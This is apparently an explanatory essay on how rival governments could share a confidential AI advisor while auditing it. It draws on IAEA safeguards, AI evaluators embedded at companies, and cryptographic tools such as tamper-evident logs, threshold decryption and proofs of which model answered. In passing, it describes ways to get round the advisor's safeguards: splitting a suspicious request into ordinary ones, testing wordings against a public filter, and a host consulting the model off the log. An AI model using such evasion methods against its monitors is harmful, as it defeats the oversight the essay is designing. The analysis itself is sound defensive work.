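In 2009 the IMF said that publication would remain voluntary because its members disagreed about how transparency affected the Fund's effectiveness in their countries. The IMF reported that at its 2024 review, a few directors wanted to abolish the option of requiring explicit consent, while a few others thought it important to keep.

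### Privilege for lawyers and for AI

Courts long ago faced a similar choice about legal advice, and in many countries they cannot force lawyers to repeat what a client told them in confidence while seeking it. The US Supreme Court gave the reasons in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A drug company's lawyers had questioned its managers about payments to foreign officials, and the tax authority wanted to see the answers. The Court ruled for the company, reasoning that lawyers need to know the facts to give sound advice and that clients will hold back if telling a lawyer creates evidence against them. The privilege covered only the conversation. The tax authority could still question the managers itself, so it was no worse off than if they had never spoken to the lawyers.

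The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham had attacked this privilege in 1827, arguing that innocent clients had nothing to fear from disclosure, so the rule mainly helped the guilty. The questions about the bank, the fish and the radar are good counterexamples, at least for states, because an innocent government would have plenty to fear from the disclosure of any of them.

A client who seeks a lawyer's help with a future crime or fraud loses attorney-client privilege, and an American judge may read the disputed documents in private to decide whether the client did so.

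Since 2025 lawyers and technology companies have debated a similar privilege for conversations with AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in a podcast interview in July 2025 that people tell ChatGPT the most personal things in their lives, and that these conversations should be protected like those with a therapist or a lawyer. He had a stake in this, because The New York Times was then seeking users' chats as evidence in a copyright suit against OpenAI. But his argument is the same as the one in *Upjohn*, that people who expect a court to read their questions will leave things out and get worse advice.

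In *Against an AI Privilege* (November 2025), the legal scholar Ira Robbins opposed a privilege for conversations with AI. He argued that existing privileges protect relationships with professionals who owe their clients duties and can lose their licences, and that a chatbot is not such a professional. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, followed similar reasoning in February 2026 in *United States v. Heppner*, where a defendant had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare material about his case. Rakoff held that the exchanges were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass users' data to the authorities.

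A treaty could deal with part of this by promising members confidentiality and punishing staff who leaked a question. It could not easily replace the lawyer's personal responsibility. A lawyer who helps plan a fraud can go to prison, which gives lawyers a reason to refuse. The members would have to train the advisor to refuse such requests and trust that the training worked.

### The aggressor's question

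Confidentiality protects an attacker's question as well as an honest one. If Member A asks its currency question to prepare an attack, the rival finds out only when the selling starts. The reasoning in *Upjohn* doesn't apply here, because the tax authority lost nothing when managers talked to their lawyers, but a superhuman plan for attacking its currency leaves the rival much worse off than if A had never asked.

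A good argument for confidentiality, and one that doesn't depend on inspection, is that the rival can use the same advisor to protect itself. It can ask every month where its currency is weak and what to do about it, and A will not see the answers. If every answer were published, the rival might not dare to ask, since doing so would reveal its weaknesses to A. Confidentiality could therefore lead to more repairs as well as more attacks.

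How much this helps depends on the time and money the repairs take. A ministry can fix a software setting in an afternoon, but a central bank may need years to build up reserves, and a poor country may know what is wrong but lack the money to fix it. The attacker also needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed.

The members could also agree on a published list of subjects the advisor must refuse to help with. That would stop a request for a nerve agent but not A's currency question, which an anxious central bank might ask in the same words. A could also split a more suspicious request into several ordinary ones. If the advisor refused whenever it was in doubt, it would turn away the central bank too.

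A defender of confidentiality might answer that governments should punish attacks and leave questions alone, as criminal law mostly does with individuals. To attack a currency, A must sell large amounts of it, and other central banks may notice in time to help. But a hack of a ministry's computers is much harder to notice, and the victim may never learn who did it.

Members could publish how much each of them uses the advisor while keeping the answers confidential. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal in which auditors of data centres learn whether a chip is in use but not what it computes. A sudden rise in A's use might make the other members suspicious, but a banking crisis in A would cause the same rise, and A might need only one short question to get a plan of attack.

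None of this lets a peaceful member prove that it is peaceful. On this point, the comparison with the IMF counts against confidential consultation. Officials who speak to the IMF in confidence are still speaking to staff who work for the whole membership and must tell the Board what it needs for its decisions. A finance minister who wanted help wrecking a neighbour's currency would have to ask economists whose job is to keep currencies stable. If the minister asked a shared advisor under confidential consultation, nobody outside the minister's own government would hear the question.

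## The case for confidential answers under joint inspection

Joint inspection would let somebody outside the minister's government read the question. A common inspectorate would search the whole query log for attempts to secretly gain an advantage and tell the members only its conclusions.

A peaceful member could then clear itself without revealing which of its banks was failing, though its neighbours would have to trust the inspectors' findings. Supporters therefore need to show that rival states can build a body they trust both to search thoroughly and to keep what it learns confidential. Their main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

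### What IAEA inspectors see and whom they may tell

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons put all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's system of declarations and inspections. Paragraph 5 of the Agency's 1972 template for safeguards agreements, *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, forbids it to publish what it learns through safeguards or pass it to any state, organisation or person. Staff may have the information if their work requires it. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, may receive specific details only to the extent the Agency needs to carry out its duties. The Agency can publish summaries of the material it safeguards if the Board approves and the states concerned agree.

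The IAEA must also ask for no more information than it needs. A state can keep a plant's especially sensitive plans on its own premises, as long as inspectors can return to read them there.

The Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that states can sign on top of the first, has opened more places to inspectors since 1997. Article 7 lets a state ask for "managed access". Plant staff may, for example, cover equipment or switch off screens before inspectors enter, provided the inspectors can still confirm that there is no undeclared activity. Article 15 requires the Agency to keep strict rules on handling confidential information, the terms of staff employment, and what happens after a breach. The Board approves these rules and reviews them periodically.

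A shared advisor's members could copy most of this. A finance ministry might keep its bank data on its own computers and let inspectors read the data there. The exception for the Board would be harder to accept because rival governments sit on it, as they do at the IMF.

### One inspection from declaration to conclusion

Suppose a state opens a plant that makes reactor fuel from uranium. Before any uranium arrives, the state describes the plant to the Agency and explains how material will move through it. They agree on where inspectors will measure. If one step involves a trade secret, the state can ask the Agency to treat that step as a separate zone, so that the accounts cover the material that enters and leaves it.

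The operator records every batch, and the state reports each month's changes within 30 days after the month ends. In this invented case, the plant starts the year with 20,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 5,000 and ships 6,000, so the books show 19,000. When the staff measure the uranium at the plant, they find 18,990.

Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, make their own measurements, take samples, test the instruments, and check their seals and cameras. On a routine visit they may go only to the agreed points. The template also caps their time. At a plant that handles 400 kilograms of plutonium, the cap is 30 × √400, or 600 person-days a year.

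The missing 10 kilograms are called "material unaccounted for". If measurement error could explain up to 15 kilograms, the inspectors have no evidence of theft. Their technical conclusion is only the amount unaccounted for and its margin of error, for one part of the plant over one period.

Other governments do not normally see the figure, but they can read the Agency's annual statement, which gives a short conclusion for each group of states. For some states, the Agency concludes that the nuclear material they declared stayed in peaceful use. For others, it concludes that all their nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, provided it has enough access to look for hidden work and has found no sign of any. If the Agency cannot verify that a state has diverted no nuclear material, the Board may report that state to the UN Security Council.

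### Whether secrecy brings inspectors more information

Inspectors who can keep secrets may also receive more of them. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) studies governments that know about another state's violations. A government with satellite photographs of a hidden nuclear plant would like others to know about the plant, but publishing the photographs would show the target what the satellites can see. *Secrets in Global Governance*, also by Carnegie and Carson, recounts that Germany released drone photographs from the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s, and Serbian leaders responded by destroying mass graves. A government could publish only its conclusions, but few would believe an interested party's accusation without evidence.

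The government could instead give the photographs in confidence to an international body with good security. The body's own experts would check them, and it would publish only its conclusions.

To test this, the two political scientists used declassified CIA files and other archives to gather data on the intelligence that governments gave the IAEA. They also analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the Agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

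Other changes could explain part of that result. In a draft chapter of the book, Carnegie and Carson argue that the end of the Cold War made the IAEA's reforms politically possible. It may also have made governments more willing to share intelligence and made some of them less interested in nuclear weapons.

The nuclear study also concerns states that inform on their rivals. Carnegie and Carson accept that governments seldom hand over evidence against themselves or their friends, so the study cannot show that a member would confide its own plans to inspectors. Their work on the World Trade Organization is more relevant here, because governments in trade disputes submit their own companies' prices and costs. Governments did this more often after the organisation improved its confidentiality rules.

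They concluded from their interviews that these bodies rarely leak. One official admitted that members of his organisation expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The members kept using those systems because the systems still shut out almost everybody else.

The nuclear findings apply best to a shared advisor in the case of tips to inspectors. If a rival's spies learned that Member A was preparing to sell the rival's currency, the rival could tell the inspectors in confidence, and the inspectors could then search A's questions. This would favour members with good spies, since they could choose which members to report and stay silent about their allies.

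### What the inspectors missed

For years before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited only three or four buildings at Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, including two reactors and a small storage facility. After the war, inspectors discovered a large research area that safeguards inspectors had never entered, where Iraq had done most of its secret development work. The Washington Institute quotes Dimitri Perricos, who led the IAEA team, on how surprised they were. The earlier inspectors' accounts of the declared material may have been accurate, but the safeguards agreement gave them little means of looking for anything else.

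According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank, several governments had briefed the IAEA since the early 1990s on possible undeclared nuclear work in Iran. In 2002, an Iranian exile group announced that the country had secret nuclear programmes. Inspectors still could not check a suspected site until Iran let them in.

A central query log would remove part of this difficulty. It would record every question to the shared advisor, so a member could not hide one the way Iraq hid a building. But the member could still ask a private system instead, and inspectors who read only the common log would not know.

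### Disputes over leaks and loyalties

The Agency also faces suspicion of its staff and of the governments that supply it with intelligence. In 2012 the Associated Press published a document that appeared to show Iranian calculations of a nuclear weapon's yield. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2012) argued that nobody knew enough about the document for it to prove anything, and that its publication mattered mostly because the IAEA was debating its methods. Even so, Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence from governments critical to verifying arms control agreements, despite the risks to the agencies that share it and the inspectors who receive it.

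The quarrel became much worse in June 2025, when Iranian officials and state-linked media accused the IAEA of passing confidential information to Israel, including the names of nuclear scientists. On 12 June the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Iran complained that the Agency's critical report had helped bring about the attack. The director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that military action was a political decision unrelated to the Agency's findings. On 2 July Iran's president put into force a law suspending cooperation with the Agency, and the inspectors left the country within days.

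Outsiders cannot reliably test the accusation about the scientists. The Agency can deny it but cannot release its files to prove the denial, because it has promised to keep them confidential. A shared advisor's inspectors would have the same problem, and any member that wanted to get rid of them could accuse them of spying.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to admit a kind of inspector. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It has therefore given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members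 have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that it cannot veto METR's conclusions.

A dispute about one number shows what such readers can contribute. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, which METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but only someone who had seen the private report could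 tell how close the estimate was to two.

Readers of METR's own assessment, published that November, had to take more on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

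The IAEA also withholds its data, but it uses published methods that governments negotiated, so those governments know roughly how far to trust its conclusions. METR's estimate depends more on the judgement of a few people. METR partly makes up for this by indicating where its conclusions rest on evidence it cannot publish. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from Anthropic's public report and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

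METR has also inspected rival companies together, as a shared advisor's inspectorate would. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company let METR use the company's most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked what it could disclose, and then wrote a single public report. OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) with the outside groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

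Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A treaty could give inspectors a budget and powers that no single member could withdraw. It would do less about the social ties, because the people who understand such a system well enough to inspect it have probably worked with the people who built it.

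### Judging a purpose

Two nuclear inspectors with good scales know what they are trying to measure and will get roughly the same weight. Small errors can still matter, because the IAEA counts eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and a plant that handled eight tonnes a year with a 1% measurement error would have an uncertainty of 80 kilograms.

An inspector who reads Member A's currency question has to decide why A asked it. Later questions may help, because a central bank worried about its loans will probably ask about repairs, while an attacker may ask how to sell without attracting attention. But an attacker who knows that inspectors are reading will also ask about repairs.

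The volume of questions makes this harder. Suppose one question in 10,000 is hostile, and an automatic screen catches nearly all hostile questions but wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. For every 10,000 questions, the inspectors would receive about 100 innocent ones and one hostile one. They would have to read all of these, and so learn what governments are worried about, and might still fail to recognise the hostile one.

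Most plans for nuclear-style inspection of AI count hardware instead. Belfield points out that one to three companies control many steps in the supply of AI chips, whereas each sensitive item on the nuclear exporters' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning any cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites, and at first giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. They concede that this could leak sensitive information. Counting chips would help inspectors find a member's private system, but they would not learn why A is interested in a currency.

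Nuclear inspectors also have more time. Safeguards aim to detect a diversion early enough for other states to respond, and a state that has diverted material usually needs weeks or months to make a weapon from it. A could begin selling within the hour, so to stop an attack, the advisor's inspectors would have to hold back a suspicious answer until somebody had read the exchange. An honest central bank in a real crisis would have to wait too.

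The safeguards template contains one exception that a shared advisor's members should probably not copy. A state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that its treaties allow, such as submarine fuel. It must promise not to make weapons from the material, but it need not tell the Agency anything classified about the project. Defence ministries would surely want a similar exemption for questions about their radar. They could then claim it for questions about breaking into another country's software, and no inspector would see those questions.

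If the inspectors found a hostile question, they would still have to decide whom to tell. The whole membership would want proof, but the proof might include a working plan against the victim. The inspectors could warn only the victim, describing the weakness but not the plan. If they had misread the question, though, the warning would expose an innocent member's worries. Publicising violations can also weaken the rules, Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, because states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it.

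### Choosing the inspectors and keeping them honest

Under the IAEA template, a state can reject an inspector, and the Agency must then propose another. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the Board considers the matter. If the seven members had the same right, each could reject inspectors from rival states, who would have the strongest motive to search hard. Without that right, a rival's national might read about the failing bank. Teams drawn by lot from several countries would be a reasonable compromise, since an inspector would find it harder to ignore a hostile question or copy an innocent one while two colleagues from other states were watching.

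Inspectors could also profit from what they read. An inspector who reads a plan to attack a currency needs only a brokerage account to trade on it, their own or a relative's, whereas using a memorised uranium centrifuge design requires a factory. The members could forbid inspectors to trade, limit each of them to one subject, and prosecute leaks. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* has separate parts on the conduct of staff and on breaches of confidentiality. Such rules work best when someone can trace a leak to its source, which is difficult if the inspector passed on an idea from memory.

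Even if the inspectors were honest, their copies of the logs would attract thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An inspectorate with copies of seven governments' most delicate questions would be a far more valuable target. The members could avoid storing all the logs in one place by keeping each log on the premises of the government that asked, as the IAEA allows for sensitive plans. But a government could then delete a question before the inspectors arrived, so the inspectors would need a way to detect tampering, like the seals the IAEA puts on uranium containers.

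## Cryptography for private questions that can still be audited

Cryptography could let the members keep their questions confidential and still catch some kinds of cheating. Web browsers already rely on a technique that would reveal if anyone deleted a question from the record. Cryptographers have also found ways to encrypt a record so that no single government can read it, to run a model on a computer whose owner cannot see the data being processed, and to prove that a particular model wrote a particular answer. Several of these tools are practical now, but one family would take days or years to produce a single page of advice.

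### A log that exposes tampering

The seal depends on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes. Changing a comma in the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

Suppose a shared advisor has answered eight questions. The service hashes each record, meaning the question and its answer, to get H1 to H8. It then hashes these in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. This structure is a Merkle tree:

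```
                    root
             /                \
         H1234                H5678
        /     \              /     \
      H12     H34          H56     H78
     /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
    H1  H2  H3  H4       H5  H6  H7  H8
```

The service sends the root to all seven members, who save it. To show an inspector later that record 3 is in the log, Member A hands over the record with H4, H12 and H5678. The inspector hashes the record to get H3, combines that with H4 to get H34, combines H34 with H12 to get H1234, and combines H1234 with H5678. If the result equals the saved root, record 3 was in the log when the members received that root. The inspector learns nothing about the contents of the other seven records.

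A proof for eight records takes three hashes because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, and each doubling of the log adds one more hash. Twenty doublings from a single record give 1,048,576 records, so proving that one record is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total about 640 bytes, the size of a short paragraph of text.

The service adds a long random number to each record before hashing it. Without that number, a rival could uncover a short question by hashing "Is our largest bank about to fail?" and a thousand similar sentences, then looking for a match in the log. Cryptographers call the hash of the record and the number a commitment. Outsiders cannot work out the record from it, and A cannot later substitute a different record.

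If A keeps its records on its own premises and deletes record 3, H3 is still in the tree, but A has no record that matches it. If A edits the record, its hash no longer matches H3. If the host of the service removes the entry from the log, the root changes, and the other governments still have the old root. Each time the log grows, the service must supply a short proof that the new tree contains the entire old tree unchanged.

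*RFC 9162* sets out this scheme for certificates, the files that let a browser check a website's identity. A log issues a signed timestamp for each certificate, and anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log's operator cannot supply it, that is evidence of misconduct or error.

A dishonest host could still keep two logs, one containing A's question for A to see and another without it for everyone else. Each would pass all the tests above. Transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* describes the usual defence against such "split views", in which outside parties called witnesses check that a log has only grown and make sure everyone sees the same version. The *tlog cosignature* specification lets users require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses before they trust a log.

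The seven members could be one another's witnesses and require five signatures on every new root. Any two groups of five share at least three members, so the host would need at least three members to sign both versions. If four signatures were enough, one dishonest member could make the fraud possible.

None of this detects a question that never entered the log. If the host lets an ally consult the advisor off the record, the tree will show no sign of it.

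### Records that open only if five members agree

Inspectors sometimes need to read a record, but if one government held the only key, it could read every record. Threshold decryption divides the key among the members so that any five can open a record together, but any four learn nothing about its contents.

A smaller case shows how this is possible. Suppose any two of three members should be able to recover a secret number, 12. A trusted dealer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 12, such as y = 12 + 5x, and gives each member one point on it: 17 at x = 1, 22 at x = 2, and 27 at x = 3. Any two members can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 12. A member with only one point can draw a line from it to any number on the axis, and so learns nothing about which number is the secret.

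To require five of the seven members, the dealer uses a curve that takes five points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Each member also applies its share of the key to the record separately, so nobody assembles the whole key, and opening one record leaves the others locked.

Member A and its three closest allies could not open another member's record under this rule. But any three members could block an inspection by withholding their shares, and any five could read everything the other two had ever asked. The five could do this secretly, because combining shares leaves no trace in the log. The members could give the inspectorate a share of its own and require it for every opening. Five hostile governments would then also have to corrupt the inspectors to read the others' records.

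### Computers that their operator cannot see into

The advisor has to read a question to answer it, so normally whoever runs its computers can read the question too. Confidential computing tries to prevent this with special hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on recent AI chips. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the machine's operator never has, and data sent between the chips is also encrypted.

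Before it accepts any question, the hardware signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, a step called attestation. A's computer checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the measurement matches the software the seven members approved. If either check fails, it does not send the question. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from iPhones, works in much the same way. Phones send data only to servers whose software appears in a public log.

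This protection slows the advisor very little. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of speed on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the loss shrank as the chips handled more work at once. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), reports a loss below 7% for a language model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. (The number of parameters, which are roughly the same as weights, is the usual measure of a model's size.) The members could therefore run a very large advisor this way with little added delay.

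But they would have to trust the hardware. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation only moves trust to the chip maker, specifically to its master keys, its built-in software and its protections against indirect leaks. States have more reason to worry about this than ordinary customers. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are American companies, so a member that distrusted Washington would have to believe that no American agency had obtained the master keys.

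The host's physical access to the machines is probably a worse problem. According to *Crypto x AI*, makers of such hardware have tended to accept weaker resistance to physical attack in return for speed. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one. A cloud company would risk its business by doing this to its customers, but a state that hosted the advisor would have laboratories, plenty of time, and a strong interest in six other governments' secrets. The members would want their own guards around the computers, as well as cameras and seals like those the IAEA uses in nuclear plants.

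### Computing on encrypted questions

Two other methods do not depend on trustworthy chips. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result that only the asker can unlock. Multi-party computation splits the data into fragments that are meaningless on their own and gives them to several computers, which work out the result together.

Addition is a simple example of the second method. Suppose two servers must add 40 and 25 without learning either number, using arithmetic that wraps around at 100. The asker splits 40 into 73 and 67, which add up to 140 and wrap to 40, and splits 25 into 90 and 35, which wrap to 25 in the same way. The first server adds 73 and 90 to get 63, and the second adds 67 and 35 to get 2. The asker adds these results to get 65, although each server saw only random-looking numbers.

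The servers must exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers, and a language model also performs operations other than addition and multiplication, which are even harder. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems from 2022 to 2026 in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* and report that these operations account for most of the overhead. The largest conventional model that any of the systems had run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a size first reached in 2024, while public models have passed a trillion.

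Das and colleagues also projected what bigger models would cost. A language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the table gives the time for one token:

| Method and system | 7–13 billion parameters | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers using keys prepared in advance (SIGMA) | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Three servers sharing the data (PUMA) | 3 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
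| Homomorphic encryption combined with multi-party computation (BumbleBee) | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption alone, one question at a time (NEXUS) | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

An answer of a thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words, from the largest of these models would take more than four days with the fastest system and over two and a half years with the slowest, so a government facing a bank run could not use any of these systems. The fastest system's times leave out the keys that the servers need beforehand, about 4.9 terabytes per query at that size.

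The systems' assumptions differ so much that Das and colleagues considered only one of 1,891 pairs directly comparable, so the general scale matters more than the differences between rows. Other work from 2026 points to the same scale. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites about five minutes per token for multi-party computation with a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) generated the whole answer under homomorphic encryption, so the asker could go offline until it was ready. With GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds on an H100, and each token then took 544 seconds.

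Private information retrieval takes much less computation and can seem to solve the same problem. It lets a reader fetch an entry from a database without the operators learning which one. Suppose two servers hold copies of a list of numbers, and the reader wants entry 3. The reader asks one server for the sum of entries 1 and 4, asks the other for the sum of entries 1, 3 and 4, and subtracts the first sum from the second. If the reader picks the extra entries at random each time, neither server can tell which entry the reader wanted, as long as they do not compare requests.

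Private retrieval works because the entries exist before anyone asks. An advisor that reasons must compute a new answer from the words of the question, and hiding those words from the computer means running the whole model under encryption, with the overheads shown in the table. Private retrieval could still be useful for an open record, because a member could look up old answers about coastal radar without revealing which ones it had read.

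### Proving which model answered

A member may worry about the answers it gets as well as who reads its questions, because the host could quietly send a rival's questions to a weaker model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof as a way for one party to prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an AI model, the statement is that a model with certain weights produced a certain answer. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights once and attaches a proof to each answer.

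Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve, which the company and its academic partners tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. This model has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token, and appears to be the largest for which anyone has produced such proofs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one H100 chip handles about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. Making the proof takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model. FlashProve is still much faster than the only earlier proof for this model, which took 14.3 hours per thousand tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve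 can prove which AI model really answered you*.

The proofs cover less than a member might assume. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that a FlashProve proof, by default, checks only a single token, the model's most likely next token. An answer that has been cut short also passes, so a host could remove a final paragraph in which the advisor warned that its plan might fail.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the entire answer, including the point where it ends. For a model with 32 billion parameters, it proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents. But Sable's proofs reveal some information about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal weights the provider wanted to keep secret. Exactness also reduces quality, because Sable proves a version of the model that calculates only in whole numbers. On a standard set of texts, this version chose the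 same most likely token as the ordinary model 86.3% of the time.

Some systems save effort by checking a random sample of the computation. If a host has falsified half the work, each check has an even chance of missing the fraud, and the chance that 20 checks all miss it is about one in a million. If the host has falsified only 1%, 20 checks will miss it 82% of the time. Song's FlashProve-Next uses this kind of sampling and leaves the normal running of the model unchanged. Its checks also cover any hidden instructions the provider has added, without revealing them. At its default settings, it tolerates fraud in just under half the work, so it is good at catching a cheap substitute model but poor at catching one altered sentence.

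Still lighter methods add almost no delay. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports about 1% extra time for a model with 13 billion parameters. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to a full run takes 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system takes 388 seconds to produce a complete proof. That scheme gives the checker some of the model's weights and internal values, which the members may not want to share.

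Checking one of Song's proofs requires both the question and the answer, so A could verify its own advice, but B could not check A's consultation without reading it. To reassure B, the service would instead have to prove that a filter the members had agreed on checked the sealed question and allowed it. The filter's verdict can be a single token, "allow" or "refuse", which is about as much as FlashProve covers by default. But the proof would also have to hide the question, and published demonstrations at this size focus on hiding the weights.

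Even a perfect proof of this kind would show B only that the filter had run, not that it could tell an attacker's currency question from an honest central bank's. If the filter were public, A could also test different wordings on its own copy until one got through. Zero-knowledge proofs would let the members keep the filter's weights secret, but then most governments couldn't test the filter themselves.

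Proofs about the advisor have a similar gap. If its developers had trained it to favour one member and then committed to those weights, every biased answer would still come with a valid proof.

### One question through a combined system

A practical design would leave out homomorphic encryption because of its slowness. It would run the advisor on confidential hardware and use a Merkle log and a threshold key for the records. Suppose A asks how to save its largest bank:

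| Step | Who learns what |
|---|---|
| A's computer checks the attestation and sends the encrypted question. | The host learns that A sent something, and roughly how long it was. |
| Inside the hardware, a filter reads the question and allows it. | No person learns anything. |
| The advisor writes its answer, and the hardware locks the full record with the threshold key. | No person learns anything yet. |
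| The hardware adds a commitment to the log, and five members' computers sign the new root. | All members learn that someone has asked a question, and when. |
| The hardware releases the answer. | A learns how to save its bank. |
| Months later, the inspectorate selects this record, and five members supply their shares. | Two inspectors learn the question, the answer and A's name. The members learn only which entry the inspectors chose. |
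| The inspectors compare the record with the log and report. | All members learn that the record is genuine and that the inspectors found nothing hostile in it. |

The hardware releases the answer only after five members have signed the root, so A cannot get advice that leaves no entry. The signatures would take seconds, which is acceptable even in a bank run. To help open the record without seeing it, the five members would send their contributions straight to a machine that only the inspectors use.

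This version of the log leaves out the asker's name, which protects A but makes it hard for inspectors to follow up a suspicion about A, because they would have to choose records at random. If A had asked ten hostile questions and the inspectors opened 5% of all records, they would have a 40% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the members put names in the log, the inspectors could concentrate on A, but everyone would also notice when A asked forty questions in one night.

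The threshold key and the log protect records only after the advisor has answered. While it is working, the question is in the hardware in readable form, so a host that had compromised the hardware could read it, or consult the advisor without logging an entry. Zero-knowledge proofs would not reveal an unlogged consultation, because nobody would know to expect a proof. Guarding the building would therefore matter more than the cryptography.

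Most of the parts exist separately, but members could not buy the whole system ready-made. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) looked at related tools for checking what data centres do under an AI treaty and judged that they were not ready to deploy. He says he is not an expert, but the prototypes described above are consistent with his view.

### Records that someone may decrypt later

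A spy can copy an encrypted record today and keep it until someone finds a way to read it. The main worry is future quantum computers. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that because of this risk, engineers have adopted quantum-resistant methods faster for exchanging encryption keys than for digital signatures.

Many of the new methods rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in a very large number of dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, found that against the current American standards, the new attack needs far more computation than older attacks, which are already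 infeasible. The algorithm's advantage grows with a quantity called the ring degree, which is only 256 in the two standards the panel considered.

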